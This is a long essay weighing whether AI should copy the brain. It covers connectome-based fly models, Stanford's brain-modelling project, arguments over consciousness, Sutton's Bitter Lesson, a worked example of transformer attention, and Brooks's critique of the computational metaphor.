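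They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and the signal spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. One of these motor neurons fired in all 100 runs with the real wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. This is good evidence that the success depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's overall statistics.

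The team also tested the model against living flies, activating chosen neurons with light. Of 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. Altogether, 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because guessing "no" for all 106 cell types would have been right 87% of the time. Excluding that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

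One correct prediction is more impressive than the percentages. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding but, unlike strong bitter signals, would not overcome a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on real flies confirmed these predictions. Researchers had learned something new about the fly from a model of its wiring that was never trained on its behaviour.

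Its failures show what the wiring map lacks. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so the model can't reproduce the effect of a neuron that works by quieting a normally active one. This is probably why it wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would have no effect on feeding. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapse, impaired feeding, as silencing the cell does. The model contains no neuropeptides, no differences in the shapes of neurons and no internal states such as hunger.

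The roundworm *C. elegans* gives more reason for caution. It has only 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986 and have since mapped about ten individual worms. Models of the worm in simulated surroundings now reproduce some of its behaviour. But after forty years, nobody has emulated it faithfully, and Shiu and colleagues acknowledge evidence that its wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads between its neurons, because the neurons also signal outside their synapses. The fly model may have done better partly because its tests involved fairly direct routes from taste or touch to movement, where wiring should matter most. It would be rash to expect similar accuracy for memory or mood.

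### Stanford's attempt without a wiring map

Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched a project on 2 November 2026 to model the human brain without mapping its cells. The team plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years and train an artificial neural network on the results, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed how much they are giving. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reports that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

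The researchers will use two kinds of scanner because each makes up for the other's weakness. A powerful MRI machine tracks blood flow and oxygen. It can locate activity to within about a millimetre but can't time it precisely. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce. It can time activity to the millisecond but is less able to locate it. Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. The team hopes the finished model will help doctors work out, for example, where to stimulate a diseased brain to return it to a healthy state.

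Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out a bolder hypothesis that a model forced to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can detect. The team thinks this detail might rival that of recordings from inside the brain. Scans seem unlikely to supply that much information. Researchers identified about 16,000 cells in the cubic millimetre of human cortex they mapped. If one cell fires ten times a second and another fires twice, a scanner that measures only their total can't distinguish them from two cells that each fire six times. Timing and behaviour will rule out some possibilities but may leave a great many. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even recordings from individual cells often fail to determine a model's parameters unless experimenters also disturb the circuit and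 see what changes. A good test would be to compare the model's fine-grained predictions with electrode recordings from patients having brain surgery.

Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex that generalised beyond its training data. It predicted how neurons would respond to new kinds of images and inferred some of the neurons' anatomical features. But it modelled individual neurons, which the scanners in the human project can't resolve.

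Neuroscientists also disagree about whether models that predict brain activity help anyone understand the brain, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports. Some months earlier, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, had expressed scepticism about such models in general, telling The Brown Daily Herald (2026), "You can’t explain one black box with another black box." This is a fair objection to calling a prediction an explanation. It has less force against the medical aim, because doctors could use a reliable prediction without understanding it, and researchers can run experiments on a model that they could never run on a patient.

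The project is less relevant to copying a mind than its name suggests. It aims at a simulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues define the term, because the network has to match the brain's activity but need not contain the brain's connections. It may not be a digital twin either, because Stanford plans to train its model across many people. Ruohan Zhang, who led a 2026 review of the subject, defines a twin as a model of one specific individual that stays connected to the living brain through new data, according to the University of Warwick. According to *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* in The Brighter Side of News, Zhang's review argues that measurement limits such twins more than computing power does, and proposes combining detailed maps of small regions with scans of the whole living brain. That would cover more than either method alone, but the modellers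 would still have to guess most of the connections.

### Whether a mind needs living cells

Bray asked how a single line of code could represent a synapse, where hundreds of proteins interact in a "mare's nest". He also argued that cells store past experience in their chemical states, and that in humans those states underlie purposeful movement and the sense of self. Signals in the brain pass back and forth in loops. He denied that the mind is separate from the brain as software is from hardware, and concluded that machines built from cell-like components might be more like us.

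Much of this is an argument for more detail, and the evidence from Usnea and the roundworm supports it. But software can hold more detail. The largest total in the table, with 300 proteins at every synapse, is about half of the 500,000 terabytes that the Wellcome Trust's report expected the images of one mouse brain to fill. Measuring the detail is harder, since electron microscopes reveal very little about which molecules a synapse contains. But not every detail has to matter. The fly model ignored nearly all of the chemistry that Bray described and was still right most of the time about feeding and grooming.

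His case for a different material is weaker. He reasoned that because nobody knows how to reproduce emotion or consciousness in a machine, something important must be missing from the microchip, but it might equally be missing from the program. In 1940 nobody knew how to make a machine play good chess, and the solution did not involve living cells.

*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) gives a more specific account of what artificial networks lack. It points to the pyramidal cells of the cortex, which have separate branches for incoming information and for feedback. Some of these cells' inputs carry the message, while others amplify it when it is useful in context. A standard artificial unit just adds its inputs. If the message is 5 and the context is 2, an adding unit gives 7, and it still gives 2 when there is no message. A unit that multiplies gives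 10 with the message and 0 without it, so context can strengthen a signal only when there is one to strengthen. The paper also mentions specialised inhibitory cells and neuromodulators such as dopamine and acetylcholine.

Engineers can write most of this in software, and Farisco and colleagues note that some large brain models already include versions of it. Their list therefore supports copying more of the brain's organisation, whatever the material. They do not claim that a conscious machine needs all of these features. They rule out reproducing human consciousness with present AI but leave open the possibility of a very different kind of consciousness. They compare the problem to creating life in a test tube, where scientists know all the molecular components of the simplest organisms but still can't assemble a living one.

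The philosopher Rosa Cao offers better support for Bray. She argues that multiple realisability becomes less likely as a function becomes more complex and integrated. A part that only has to add is easy to replace. A replacement for a neuron might have to respond to dozens of chemicals, change with experience and alter its neighbours, and perhaps very little besides a cell can do all that at once. On this argument, cells are special because of what they can do, so an artificial component that did the same things could still replace them.

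### A simulated storm and a simulated sum

Even if researchers overcame all of these difficulties and ran a complete emulation, Searle would still object that it was only a description of thinking, just as a simulated storm is only a description of rain and makes nothing wet. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, reply that a simulated calculation is a calculation. If someone simulates Marr's cash register on a laptop and enters prices of 3 and 4, the result is 7, a total that a shopkeeper could charge a customer.

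Both examples are correct, so the dispute is about which one a particular mental capacity resembles. A physicist commenting on the analysis in The New Atlantis defended emulation by asking whether a computer can simulate a jet engine. It can, which shows that physical complexity does not prevent simulation. But the example does not answer Searle's objection, because a simulated engine cannot power a plane.

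A capacity is like the sum if having it only means getting from the right information to the right result. Planning a route, playing chess and recalling a telephone number seem to be like this. An emulation that planned a good route would really have planned it, and a traveller could follow it. Releasing adrenaline is more like the storm, because a simulated gland releases none. Some capacities only need equipment. An emulated brain can't lift a cup on its own, but it could with a robotic arm.

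It is harder to say whether an emulation would feel anything. If pain is just whatever detects damage, seizes attention and makes an animal avoid the cause, an emulation that did all of this would be in pain, but it would feel nothing if pain is something that brain tissue produces, as a gland produces adrenaline. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another, falls between Bray's position and the functionalists'. Its supporters hold that a digital simulation of a brain can't be conscious, however accurate, because the chip's physical parts don't interact as neurons do. But they think a silicon machine with neuron-like parts and the right feedback loops could be. The theory is contested. If moral judgment requires feeling, it is also uncertain whether an emulation could make moral judgments.

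Experiments can settle how much detail an emulation needs in order to behave correctly. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend gathering complete recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies. Researchers could then build models with and without neuropeptides, for example, and see which ones correctly predict the effect of silencing a neuron. If adding chemistry stopped improving the predictions, that would count against Bray's demand for ever more chemical detail. If even very detailed models kept failing, emulation would look much less promising.

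No experiment of this kind can show whether an emulation feels anything. An accurate emulation of a person would say that it was in pain whether or not it was, because it would reproduce the processes that make the person say so. Gradually replacing a patient's neurons with chips wouldn't help either, since chips that worked perfectly would leave the patient's reports unchanged. Studies of people can reveal which brain processes accompany conscious experience, and might eliminate some theories. But every subject in those studies has a living brain, so the results can't show whether consciousness depends on those processes or on being alive.

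## The case for building without the brain

The case against copying the brain, whether its methods or its cells, is that evolution reached the brain's design under constraints that engineers don't share. A brain has to grow from a single cell, run on food, fit inside a skull and use cells that signal slowly. Evolution could also only modify the nervous systems that animals already had. Engineers with fast chips and a power station face a different problem, so the brain's design may not be the best solution to it.

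### What speed and memory make possible

Shashua made this argument in his 2012 reply to *Nature*, starting from the principle that a machine's hardware and methods should suit each other. The brain's parts are slow, so it has to do a great deal at once. If a neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to respond, someone who recognises a face in half a second has used at most about 100 steps in sequence, so each step has to involve a vast number of neurons working in parallel. A processor 100,000 times as fast could take ten million steps in the same time, enough to try many possibilities one after another. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated some 200 million moves a second and drew on stored openings and solved endgames. In three minutes it could evaluate 36 billion moves, far more than any grandmaster could.

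Computers can also store practically unlimited data, so they can learn from far more examples than people need. The pedestrian detector that Shashua's company built for Volvo learned from millions of pictures. Since a computer can store that many, Shashua saw no need for it to learn from as few as a person does.

Later events supported him on data more than on architecture. He described computer architectures as usually flat, yet the image-recognition networks of the 2010s had dozens or hundreds of layers and ran on chips that do many calculations at once. That sounds more like his description of the brain than like Deep Blue. But more realistic biology was not critical to the breakthrough, which *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) attributes to bigger networks, huge sets of labelled images and efficient training on modern hardware.

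Shashua's argument needs only a modest form of multiple realisability. Marr's cash register and the child with a pencil follow the same procedure, whereas Deep Blue and Kasparov shared only a task. A shared task is enough for an engineer who wants good chess. But whether two systems carry out the same function depends on how finely one describes the function. Kasparov could also learn a new game from a page of rules or explain a move to a pupil, and Deep Blue could do neither. Anyone who claims that a machine does what a brain does by other means therefore has to specify which function they share.

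### The bitter lesson

Shashua gave a reason to expect un-brain-like strategies to succeed. Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that general strategies usually do. The argument of Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers will soon have far more of it than they have now.
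2. Building human knowledge into a system helps in the short term and is satisfying to do.
3. In the long run such systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to benefit from more computation.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, which are general methods that keep improving as computation grows.

He concludes that researchers should build in ways of making discoveries and leave out what people have already discovered. His first example is chess, and Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, and later replaced them with networks that learn from examples.

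Four fields is a small sample, and in all four a program could get plenty of practice material and clear feedback on whether its answers were right. A robot learning to care for a frail patient would have neither. The first premise also describes a trend that could end. Still, the pattern is striking, and the researchers on the losing side were often the experts.

"The Bitter Lesson" is a much stronger argument against hand-coded knowledge than against neuroscience. Sutton criticizes building in "how we think we think", and the chess programmers who lost had relied on human understanding of the game, not on neuroscience. Vision is a less clear case, because the work that was replaced included Marr's brain-inspired theory, which started from edges. But the failure was in writing the edge detectors by hand. The networks that replaced them learned to detect edges by themselves, and they kept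 convolution, a structure with roots in research on the visual cortex.

Sutton's conclusion is therefore compatible with borrowing from the brain as Hassabis proposes. If neuroscientists found a learning rule in the brain that kept improving with more computation, it would be the kind of general method Sutton recommends. He has more reason to object to copying a finished circuit, which contains the results of evolution's search and one animal's learning. The history he cites doesn't test that approach, though, because none of his examples involved a copied circuit.

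Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, objecting to the idea that computation had won without human design. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), he argued that search and learning succeeded only because people chose suitable architectures for them. He is right that nobody has succeeded with pure search or pure learning. Sutton can accept this, since somebody has to design the general methods. The open question is where good architectures come from, and the most successful recent one did not come from neuroscience.

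### How a transformer relates words

Before 2017, the leading language programs were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary. Each step depends on the result of the one before it, so these networks make poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was designed for translation and avoids this problem by comparing all the words with one another at the same time.

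Take the phrase "the river bank". The program represents each word as a list of numbers. It multiplies that list by weights learned in training to produce three new lists. The query works like a search request, the key like a label that requests can match, and the value is the information the word passes on. To update "bank", the program multiplies its query by each word's key, position by position, and adds up the products. If the query is (2, 0, 1, 0) and the key for "river" is (1, 0, 2, 0), the total is 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4. It then divides by the square root of the key's length, here 2, to keep the scores from growing too large. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

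weight = e^score / (the sum of e^score for all the words)

| Word | Key | Query times key | Score | e^score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

Finally, the program multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives (0.79, 0.12). If the first number stands for water and the second for money, the value for "bank" was balanced evenly between them, but the mixture leans heavily towards water. The numbers in a real model rarely have such clear meanings. The program adds the mixture to the word's earlier numbers, passes the sum through a small network of ordinary units, and repeats the process in the next layer. The 2017 version had two stacks of six layers and ran eight such comparisons side by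 side, with keys 64 numbers long.

The number of comparisons a transformer makes grows with the square of the text's length, so three words need nine and a thousand words need a million. But chips can do many of these comparisons at the same time. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips, the larger version of the transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on a standard 100-point scale. Hardware was part of the reason for this result, which shows that transformers suit the chips engineers had but not that recurrence is a worse basis for intelligence.

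### How it differs from a brain

Activity in the brain circulates in loops and continues between inputs, whereas information in a basic transformer moves only upwards through the layers. When a language model writes, it adds each new word to the text and processes the longer text, so the text serves as its working memory.

A transformer also runs in separate steps. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the model's single set of activations per word fragment with the 250 to 1,000 readings a second that researchers typically take of the brain's electrical activity. Nothing happens in the model between steps, so the difference is not only one of speed. The Transmitter points out that ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds when asked to before naming the capital of Canada, unless it runs a separate program to do the waiting.

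The brain represents the order of events partly through activity that changes over time. The calculation above ignores order, so "river the bank" would give the same result for "bank". Vaswani and colleagues therefore add to each word a pattern of numbers, computed from sine and cosine waves, that marks its position.

The multiplication is also unusual because a query and a key are both signals that depend on the current text, whereas an ordinary artificial unit multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight. The Transmitter calls multiplying two such signals awkward for neurons. Neurons may still be able to do it, since neuroscientists have long used multiplication to model how context changes a neuron's response.

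Some of these departures create problems. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a number-guessing game in which Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) answered that its number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70. Keeping track of a changing situation can require each update to build on the last. In a transformer, each such update has to happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many updates can be made.

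Transformers often avoid keeping a running answer by going back over the text. To find whether eight digits contain an odd number of 1s, a recurrent network updates its answer eight times. A transformer can combine the digits into pairs, the pairs into fours, and the two fours into a final answer, which takes three layers. Models can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, but Mozer and colleagues consider this wasteful for things that people track without effort. They want to restore recurrence, which is a feature of the brain, but their main reason is mathematical, and an engineer could reach the same conclusion without studying neurons.

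### What the leading systems could do in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

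PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Linford's (2026) news digest, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008, though a digest is a weak source for a mathematical proof.

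The same systems have clear weaknesses. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest on a test of factual recall and hallucination, but got only 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared new models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but judged it bad at software engineering.

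The companies behind the three November models keep the weights private and do not publish full designs, so outsiders can't tell how closely these models follow the 2017 transformer, or whether engineers have already restored some recurrence. The best evidence about brain-inspired design concerns transformers in general. König and Negrello say that scaling, optimisation tricks and engineering constraints often drive progress on transformers, with biology playing "at most a peripheral role".

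If that is right, finding software flaws and answering expert questions do not require a close copy of the brain. The brain may still be the only proof that human-level general intelligence is possible, but transformers have shown that a design somewhat different from the brain can produce many individual abilities. This weakens the argument for considering only designs that closely resemble the brain. Neuroscience may still have more to offer, especially for robots and for machines that keep learning.

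### Whether the brain might do something similar

Transformers may be more like the brain than they seem. Each weight in the example depends on the total of e^score for all three words, 11.11, but a single synapse has no access to such a total. In *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023) suggest that it could come from astrocytes, brain cells that wrap around synapses. One human astrocyte can cover between 270,000 and 2 million synapses. In the proposed circuit, the synapses first store each word as it arrives. When a query follows, the astrocyte pools the signals around it and scales the synapses down by the total. Kozachkov and colleagues showed mathematically that an artificial network of this kind approximates a transformer's attention, but they did not show that any brain works this way.

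König and Negrello look for a counterpart to attention in the cortical column. They propose that feedback from elsewhere in the cortex acts as the query, signals from neighbouring columns act as keys, and the column's incoming stream carries the values. Garavaglia and Giunti (2026), in *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads*, make a related proposal about the brain's language regions. They predict that more fibres should run from the temporal language regions to the frontal ones than back, because in their layout every layer sends signals forward but the last layer sends none back. With six layers the ratio would be 6 to 5. With 100 it would be 100 to 99, a difference that would be very hard to measure. A difference in fibre numbers could also have many other causes. Garavaglia and Giunti say it is still an open question whether the brain has the required organisation.

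If one of these proposals is correct, attention is a much stronger case of multiple realisability than chess, since brains and computers would share a procedure as well as a task. But engineers would have found the procedure first, without looking for it in the brain, so the match would be poor evidence that they needed the brain as a guide. Supporters of neuroscience could still welcome it as validation of the transformer.

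### Birds and aeroplanes

People on both sides compare AI with the aeroplane. The Wright brothers studied birds and took from them the wing and a way of balancing. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards steady themselves by twisting their wing tips, so the brothers built wings that twisted. They left out feathers and flapping, and used an engine and propellers for thrust. Later designers replaced the twisting wings with hinged flaps. Balloons had already carried people for more than a century without copying birds.

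The history of flight supports borrowing selectively from nature, but it doesn't show which features of the brain to borrow. The Wrights could measure a wing shape's lift in a wind tunnel. Nobody has an equivalent way to separate the parts of the brain that produce intelligence from the parts that only keep cells alive. The analogy can therefore illustrate opposing positions without supporting either. Someone who favours artificial networks can say that weighted connections are the wing and brain chemistry is the feathers, while Bray could say that the chemistry is the wing.

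The analogy between birds and aircraft is more useful as a reminder that different designs have different strengths. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean, but it can't land on a branch. An engineer who wanted to build a machine that could land on one would have good reason to go back to studying birds.

### What success at tasks leaves open

Defenders of the brain as a template reply that transformers also borrow from it, since they are networks of weighted connections. In *AI and the Human Brain*, Hurt reports the view that it is no accident that the most biologically inspired models perform best. This is plausible when neural networks are compared with hand-written rules. It fits less well when neural networks are compared with each other, because the transformer overtook recurrent designs that resembled the brain more closely.

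A machine's performance also doesn't show whether it works as people do. Sutton recalls that chess researchers dismissed Deep Blue's search because people didn't play that way, but that objection would have been fair only if Deep Blue had been meant as a model of human thinking.

Whether such a machine has a mind is a separate question. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that AI systems "do not understand anything" and that a maggot knows the world in a way no computer does. He links knowledge to interacting with an environment. If understanding depends on that interaction, a machine could solve a hard problem in mathematics without proving him wrong, but his claim doesn't limit which problems a machine can solve.

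The features that transformers lack could matter more for consciousness than for performance. An article in The Transmitter describes slowing a supposedly conscious program to one step a year, and raises the question of whether it would spend the year frozen in a single experience. The program would give the same answers at any speed. If carrying out the right steps is enough for consciousness, the slow program would be as conscious as the fast one. But if consciousness depends on continuous activity, as the article says most theories seem to assume, a machine that runs in discrete steps might lack it however well it performs.

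## The circularity objection

Supporters and opponents of copying the brain both compare it with the computer, as if scientists had formed their picture of each independently. Brooks questioned that independence in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, his 2012 reply to *Nature*. He described an "intellectual cul-de-sac" in which our idea of computation comes from a person and our idea of the brain comes from computation. His evidence was mostly historical.

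### From a clerk to a computer and back

In 1936, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing wanted to know which mathematical problems a fixed procedure can decide, so he needed an exact account of what following a procedure involves. He took a human computer with pencil and paper as his model. The result was an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, one square at a time. It has a finite number of states. Its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way the tape moves and which state comes next.

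Suppose such a machine has to add one to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, it turns the last two digits into 0 and the next into 1, leaving 1100, which is twelve.

Turing modeled his machine only on the way a clerk follows rules. The machine has no body and no understanding of what the numbers are for, and nobody else writes on its tape. These omissions didn't matter for a proof about mathematics, but Brooks worries that a notion of computation based on whole numbers is too limited for living things.

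In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, applied similar ideas to the brain. They left out its chemistry, noted that a neuron either fires or doesn't, and modelled networks of neurons as logic gates. A neuron that fires only when both of its inputs fire computes "and", while one that fires when either does computes "or". According to an article on the history of computer design in Communications of the ACM, they claimed that their networks could compute the same things as Turing machines if given a tape and a device to scan it. A theory that treats the brain alone as a Turing machine therefore needs something inside the head to do the job of the clerk's paper. Brooks adds that McCulloch and Pitts placed everything psychological in these networks, which goes much further than claiming that neurons can do logic.

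Brooks's reply omits the next link, the mathematician John von Neumann's 1945 report on EDVAC, a planned computer that would keep its program and data in the same memory. The report's only citation was to McCulloch and Pitts, as The Transmitter notes. Von Neumann borrowed their neuron-like notation for drawing circuits and called the machine's main parts "organs". According to Carleton College, this let him explain what each part did without choosing the components. He left out the brain's parallel processing, since EDVAC would fetch and carry out instructions through a single connection to its memory. He was well aware of such differences, although he considered the nervous system "prima facie digital".

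The historical evidence for a circle is weaker than it first seems. Lectures that von Neumann wrote in 1945 show that he knew Turing's paper, but he used it to explain what is computable, not how to build anything. He remarked that nobody can wait "all eternity" for an answer. An article in Communications of the ACM finds no important feature of his design that could have come only from Turing, and groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and the University of Pennsylvania had begun building computers without knowing Turing's work. The neuron notation doesn't seem to have been essential either, and engineers could probably have built much the same machine without referring to neurons. Von Neumann lectured in the notation to a team building a computer for the US Navy, and one member recalled that they weren't ready for it because its concepts didn't come from electronics.

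Neuroscience borrowed more deeply from computing than AI did from neuroscience. Brooks says computational neuroscientists have assumed for 70 years that the brain is a computer in Turing's sense. AI researchers now look to that neuroscience for ideas, but they have borrowed its weighted connections and left out most of the other things neurons do. When Hassabis proposed finding out which algorithms the brain uses, he was already assuming that it uses algorithms.

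### The argument in steps

Brooks doesn't set his argument out formally. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Turing's notion of computation comes from a person calculating on paper, and it omits much of what living things do.
2. Neuroscientists describe the brain as a computer in Turing's sense, and they run their models of it on computers.
3. These descriptions miss some of the brain's complexity.
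4. Engineers who model a machine on the brain are therefore modelling it on a description that computers have already shaped.
5. Their machine will tend to lack whatever the description misses, and some of that may matter for intelligence.
6. Modelling machines on the brain will therefore probably not be enough to make them intelligent.

Brooks says much more about how the descriptions arose than about why the missing parts should matter for intelligence. He accordingly concludes only that such modelling "will probably not be enough". He doesn't call it a fallacy or claim that it is useless, and it could be insufficient but still necessary. Whether the circularity is a fault in anyone's reasoning is a separate question.

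Brooks does not think that minds are beyond the reach of machines. In his talk *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor* (2019), he called himself a "materialist reductionist". He accepted the conjecture behind the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. He objected to the workshop proposal's next step, which jumped from machines in general to "an automatic calculator".

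### How the available machines shaped theories of thought

The 2012 reply is very short, and Brooks's much longer paper *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) gives better evidence for the reply's central claim. Brooks argued that researchers' theories of thought had followed the computers they happened to have.

He compared two groups that were trying to explain intelligence in the mid-twentieth century. The cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in animals and machines, worked with analog devices, which use smoothly varying quantities such as voltages to represent other quantities. They described animals in terms of feedback and stability. The founders of AI had digital computers and, from the late 1950s, Lisp, a programming language in which a dozen lines could replace hundreds. Lisp made it easy to write programs that search through possible moves or proofs, and AI researchers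 came to explain thinking mainly as search.

The two groups were explaining the same animals but reached different theories, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that their equipment influenced their theories. People may also choose equipment to suit a theory they already hold, and Brooks admitted that he couldn't separate cause from effect in the case of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics.

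Turing's later work is a clearer example. In 1948 he considered building a thinking machine with cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, and observed that it would still have no contact with "food, sex, sport". He judged the project too large and recommended starting with games and code-breaking, which need little contact with the outside world. This was sensible given the technology of the time, but Brooks complains that later researchers forgot the practical reason and treated thinking without a body as the natural place to start.

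### Animals that change their surroundings

Brooks thinks this history has drawn attention away from how animals live. An animal has to respond to many kinds of stimulus over a long time, and its responses change its surroundings and therefore the stimuli it meets next. His example is social insects, whose behaviour depends on the nest they have built and on what their siblings are doing inside it.

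Like an ant, a Turing machine acts on its own past work, because it reads marks that it made earlier. But nothing else writes on the machine's tape, whereas an ant may return to a tunnel and find that rain has flooded it or that another ant has dug further. To predict the ant's behaviour, one has to describe the nest and the weather as well as the ant's nervous system.

The computer comparison may also have led researchers to overlook the body's chemical signals. In 1991 Brooks complained of "electrocentrism", by which he meant treating the brain as an electrical device because computers are electrical. The brain sits in a "soup of hormones" and exchanges chemical messages with the rest of the body, and he thought hormones played a nearly dominant role in behaviour.

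In a 2019 talk, Brooks added the case of a flatworm with about 2,000 neurons. Around 1960, experimenters transplanted brains between worms and sometimes put them in backwards. A worm with a backwards brain walked backwards at first, then gradually improved. Different behaviours returned at different speeds, and some never returned. If the brain went in at a right angle, nothing recovered, because its connections no longer met the worm's nerve cords. Brooks thinks growth and adaptation explain this better than computation does, since a computer with its cables in the wrong sockets doesn't usually repair itself.

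Brooks also described how jellyfish coordinate their swimming. A signal spreads from a central clock and reaches distant parts of the body later and weaker. In some species, parts that receive a weaker signal respond to it faster. If one part gets the signal after 10 milliseconds and waits 30, and another gets it after 30 and waits 10, both contract at 40 milliseconds. He suggested that an engineer's theory of control and synchronisation might describe this better than information processing does.

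### Robots without a central model

Brooks developed his alternative by building robots. Earlier robots, such as Shakey, which researchers at SRI in California built in the late 1960s, used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and then moved. They were extremely slow, even in rooms arranged for them. One of them, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

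In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed dividing the work differently. His robots had no central model. Their parts ran in parallel, each connecting sensing directly to action. For example, a robot might have one part that turns it away from anything close and another that steers it towards open space. Neither part contains a map, but together they take the robot down a corridor, and someone watching might say that it wanted to reach the far end. Brooks argues that much intelligence arises this way, from a body's interaction with its surroundings, and often can't be located in a single place inside the machine.

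He reported that his robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices. He also pointed to two teams, at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon University, building road-following vehicles. Programs that built three-dimensional models of the road had produced "ludicrously wrong" results. Under pressure to give working demonstrations, both teams instead steered by where the road appeared in the camera's picture, and both succeeded.

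Following a road and crossing an office are fairly simple tasks, but planning next month's journey seems to require representing places that are out of sight. Brooks allowed for this more than his titles suggest. A later history, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply to critics that robots could have partial models of the world. He was rejecting a complete and objective inventory of everything in it. Another critique, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted his emphasis on complete agents in real surroundings but denied that they had to be robots. It proposed programs that act inside operating systems and databases, which are also real environments and are much cheaper for experiments.

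This alternative was not simply a demand for more biology. Brooks warned in 1991 that nervous systems probably contain evolutionary leftovers that engineers would waste their time copying. At that time he was objecting to a particular design of computer, and he still described his robots as running on a kind of computation that was closer to "biological computation" than ordinary computers were.

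### From one kind of computer to computation itself

Brooks's doubts later widened. In 2001 he stopped building humanoid robots to study what makes some matter alive, and in *Beyond Computation* (2002) he said that everyone had become "computation-centric". By 2019 he was asking whether computation was the right way to think about brains at all.

Brooks pointed out that even computers don't fit the usual picture of computing, in which a number is stored in one place and an instruction acts on it in another. A modern processor may have 180 instructions under way at once. He also cited a study in which researchers used neuroscientists' methods on an old microprocessor that ran video games. They found 98 transistors, out of roughly 4,000, whose loss stopped Donkey Kong but not other games. No computer scientist believes that a chip has transistors dedicated to a particular game. Brooks concluded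 that neuroscientists need better ideas about what they are looking for. However, the study isn't evidence against the brain being a computer, because the methods also failed on an actual computer.

Two members of his audience defended computation. The philosopher David Chalmers called it a "broad church" that includes parallel, continuous and adaptive kinds, and suggested looking for the right kind of computation instead of a replacement for it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik said that the computational metaphor had lasted because it works, and that people can better predict what a four-year-old will do if they think of the child's mind in computational terms. Brooks agreed but suggested that computation might be a good model of only some aspects of the mind.

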